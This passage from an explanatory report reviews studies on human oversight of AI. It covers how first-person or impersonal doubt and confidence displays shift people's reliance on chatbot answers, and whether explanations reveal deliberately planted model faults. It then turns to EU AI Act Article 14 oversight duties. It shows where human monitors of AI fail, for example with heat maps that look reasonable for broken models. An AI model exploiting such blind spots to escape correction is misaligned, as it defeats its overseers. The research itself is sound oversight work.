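The search engine experiment also measured how the system's expressions of doubt affect people's decisions. Kim and colleagues gave 404 US participants eight yes-or-no medical questions that few people could answer from memory. One group worked without AI. The other three saw the search engine's answers, four of which were right and four wrong. In two of these groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with doubt, either impersonal ("It's not clear, but...") or in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...").

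| | No AI | AI without doubt | AI with impersonal doubt | AI with first-person doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 114 | 104 | 94 | 92 |
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.66 |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | n/a | 3.25 | 3.36 | 2.91 |

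When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, this raised users' accuracy by about nine percentage points compared with AI that expressed no doubt. The gain from impersonal doubt was smaller and may be due to chance. First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system, so a company that adds honest warnings may lose customers to one that doesn't.

The group without AI did best, because the AI was wrong half the time. Access to the AI raised people's accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5% when the AI was right, and lowered it from 64.7% to 33.0% when the AI was wrong. If these effects were the same for a better system, that system would improve people's overall accuracy only if it was right more than about 75% of the time. This is close to the threshold in a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, who estimated that a diagnostic aid becomes worse than none when its reliability falls below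 about 70%.

When the AI expressed doubt, people accepted fewer wrong answers, but those in the first-person group still accepted nearly half of them. People in that group gave the right answer 43.6% of the time when the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, and 52.0% of the time when it was wrong and expressed doubt. When the AI was right, doubt lowered their accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.2%.

On these figures, first-person doubt improves accuracy overall if at least 26% of the answers that express it are wrong. The strong detector's alarms would barely meet that threshold, since 27% of them were true. For impersonal doubt, the threshold is about 43%. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis that weights all mistakes equally, regardless of harm.

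Because the researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random, their results show only the effect of the wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how well a model's answers convey its actual confidence to readers. Its 301 participants read answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. With the models' ordinary explanations, these estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. If each method wrongly flagged 5% of right answers, and its scores for right and wrong answers followed bell curves of equal width, the readers' estimates would flag about 10% of wrong answers and the internal probabilities 24% to 29%.

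Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

However, their own answers to the questions did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. A warning that an answer may be wrong does not supply the right one, and these participants had only their own knowledge to find it. The same warning would be more useful to someone who could check the answer by phoning the bank or looking in the database.

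How often people rely on an answer depends heavily on the exact phrase that opens it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". Kim and colleagues' participants went along with far more of the answers that expressed doubt in the first person, 73.4%. One likely reason is that the search engine in their study followed its doubt with a full paragraph and links, which may have restored the confidence that the opening words removed.

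### Newer tests of confidence displays

More detailed warnings do not necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a small OpenAI model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The other groups each saw one kind: a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or a red highlight on each uncertain word.

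Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often. People may have assumed that the words without a highlight were approved, which would be another case of trusting the absence of a warning. The diagram did not increase agreement, but it led people to do fewer internet searches and open fewer links. They seem to have treated studying the display as a substitute for checking. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Each kind of score had its own visual design, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the detail from that of the design.

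In a much larger experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Most versions included a confidence indicator or a list of sources. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked low-confidence at 3.62. The difference was small, even though one version of the label gave the confidence as either 85% or 30%.

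Participants had just as much trouble judging the answers themselves. They rated right answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, a difference equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.55. One of the wrong answers gave a starting dose five times too high. Participants were only giving opinions of a screenshot, so people who had to take the drug might have been more careful.

After learning whether the answer was right, people lost more trust on average if the chatbot had shown high confidence (0.57 points) than if it had shown low confidence (0.41). In the interviews, too, participants could accept unnecessary doubt but regarded a confident error as serious. These results seem to conflict with the finding that false alarms do more damage than misses, possibly because a screenshot shows only one false alarm, which is easy to forgive, whereas the students in the 2007 experiment had to deal with many.

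Respondents to Kelley and colleagues' survey disliked general warnings that AI makes mistakes and preferred guidance on checking results. Most of them already knew that AI makes mistakes, and a general warning couldn't help them judge a particular answer because it is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Whether explanations expose a faulty model

If a system cannot report its own fault, an explanation of how it reached its answer might let the user find the fault. Researchers can test this by planting a fault in a model and asking people to judge the model with the help of explanations. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two such designs. In one, people see a faulty model's predictions, with or without explanations, and say what is wrong and whether they would trust the model. In the other, they choose between a sound model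 and a faulty one that scores about equally well in tests.

In an encouraging early study, *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues trained an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 students who had studied machine learning, ten trusted the classifier after seeing its predictions. Only three did after they also saw which parts of each image had driven the prediction.

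In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) used a wider range of faults. They asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells software for recognising dog breeds. The testers saw photographs, the model's labels and heat maps of the image areas that influenced each label. They rated whether they would recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for the three kinds of heat map.

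| Model | Median ratings | What the testers relied on |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4, 4, 3 | Partly the heat maps |
| Trained on wrongly labelled images | 1, 2, 1 | The wrong labels |
| Had learned to recognise the background | 2, 2, 3 | The heat maps, but with wide disagreement |

The testers also rejected a model whose final layer the researchers had reset to random values, and a model tested on breeds it had never learned. In both cases, they recognized the fault from the wrong labels. So for three of the four faults, the testers hardly needed the explanations.

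A model that recognises backgrounds is the harder case, because its labels can be right for the wrong reason. Its heat maps showed the fault, and most testers noticed that the highlighted area was not where they expected, but some still recommended the model. With two of the three kinds of map, testers gave it a lower median rating than the sound model. This suggests that the maps helped somewhat, but all the testers saw maps, so there is no comparison group without them. Adebayo and colleagues add that people may rely less on the labels in subjects they know nothing about.

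The maps can also fail to show a fault. In separate tests without human judges, some methods produced nearly the same map after the researchers reset the model's upper layers, so a user would see a reasonable explanation from a broken model.

Later work narrowed the conditions under which explanations help. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, compared real explanations with placebos and found that the real ones helped people's decisions only slightly and sometimes made them worse. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found explanation methods ineffective at revealing a misleading pattern in the training data to users who did not already know what to look for, especially when the pattern was hard to see, such as a slight blur. Ribeiro's students had an advantage because snow is easy to recognise and name.

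By contrast, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported favourable results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), from five studies with 731 people, most of whom solved mazes with AI help. People accepted wrong answers less often when explanations made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. A route drawn through the maze makes checking easy because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

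A chatbot's written explanation can share the faults of its answer, because the same model produces both. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people trust both right and wrong answers more. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was (0.57).

In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the wrong answer to a physics problem showed neat working but multiplied force by mass instead of dividing. The working could have helped a reader who knew the rule catch the error in seconds, but its orderly steps and definite result could have misled one who didn't. Sources can mislead in a similar way. One of Kim and colleagues' participants assumed that an answer was right if the title of a linked page agreed with it.

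### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many used in areas like hiring, credit and education, but not an ordinary chatbot used for general questions. Among other things, the overseers must be able to monitor the system's operation, detect and address "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

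Other articles support this task. Providers must build in automatic logging, state the system's accuracy and known limitations in its instructions, and make it as resilient as possible to errors and faults. They must also monitor its performance after sale and report serious incidents. Organisations that use the systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these provisions requires a system to detect and report every one of its own failures.

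The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The studies suggest that people handle a malfunction much more easily when there is an obvious sign of it than when the output looks normal. A person can stop a system after a clear alarm, and Adebayo and colleagues' testers readily rejected models whose labels were visibly wrong. But readers of ordinary chatbot explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and overriding an answer didn't help people who had no other source of information.

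Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on automation. That awareness may not be enough to prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other evidence contradicts it. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Kim and colleagues, writing about the draft Act, recommended that regulators avoid blanket requirements for expressions of uncertainty until there is more research, because the effects depend so much on the wording.

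Most participants in the AI studies were members of the public answering unfamiliar questions in a single session. A trained loan officer who sees hundreds of similar cases knows more about the task and has more time to learn how a system behaves. But the officer would also see long runs of correct results while other work was waiting, and even experts become complacent under those conditions.

The Act doesn't specify how many dysfunctions an overseer must catch, whereas the US emissions rule specifies how wide a leak must be to turn on the warning light. A provider could measure how many faults overseers catch by planting known ones, such as altered figures or outdated records, among real cases. Airports already do this with baggage screeners, by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags. Regularly planting faults might also keep overseers more alert when the system otherwise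 seems almost never to fail.
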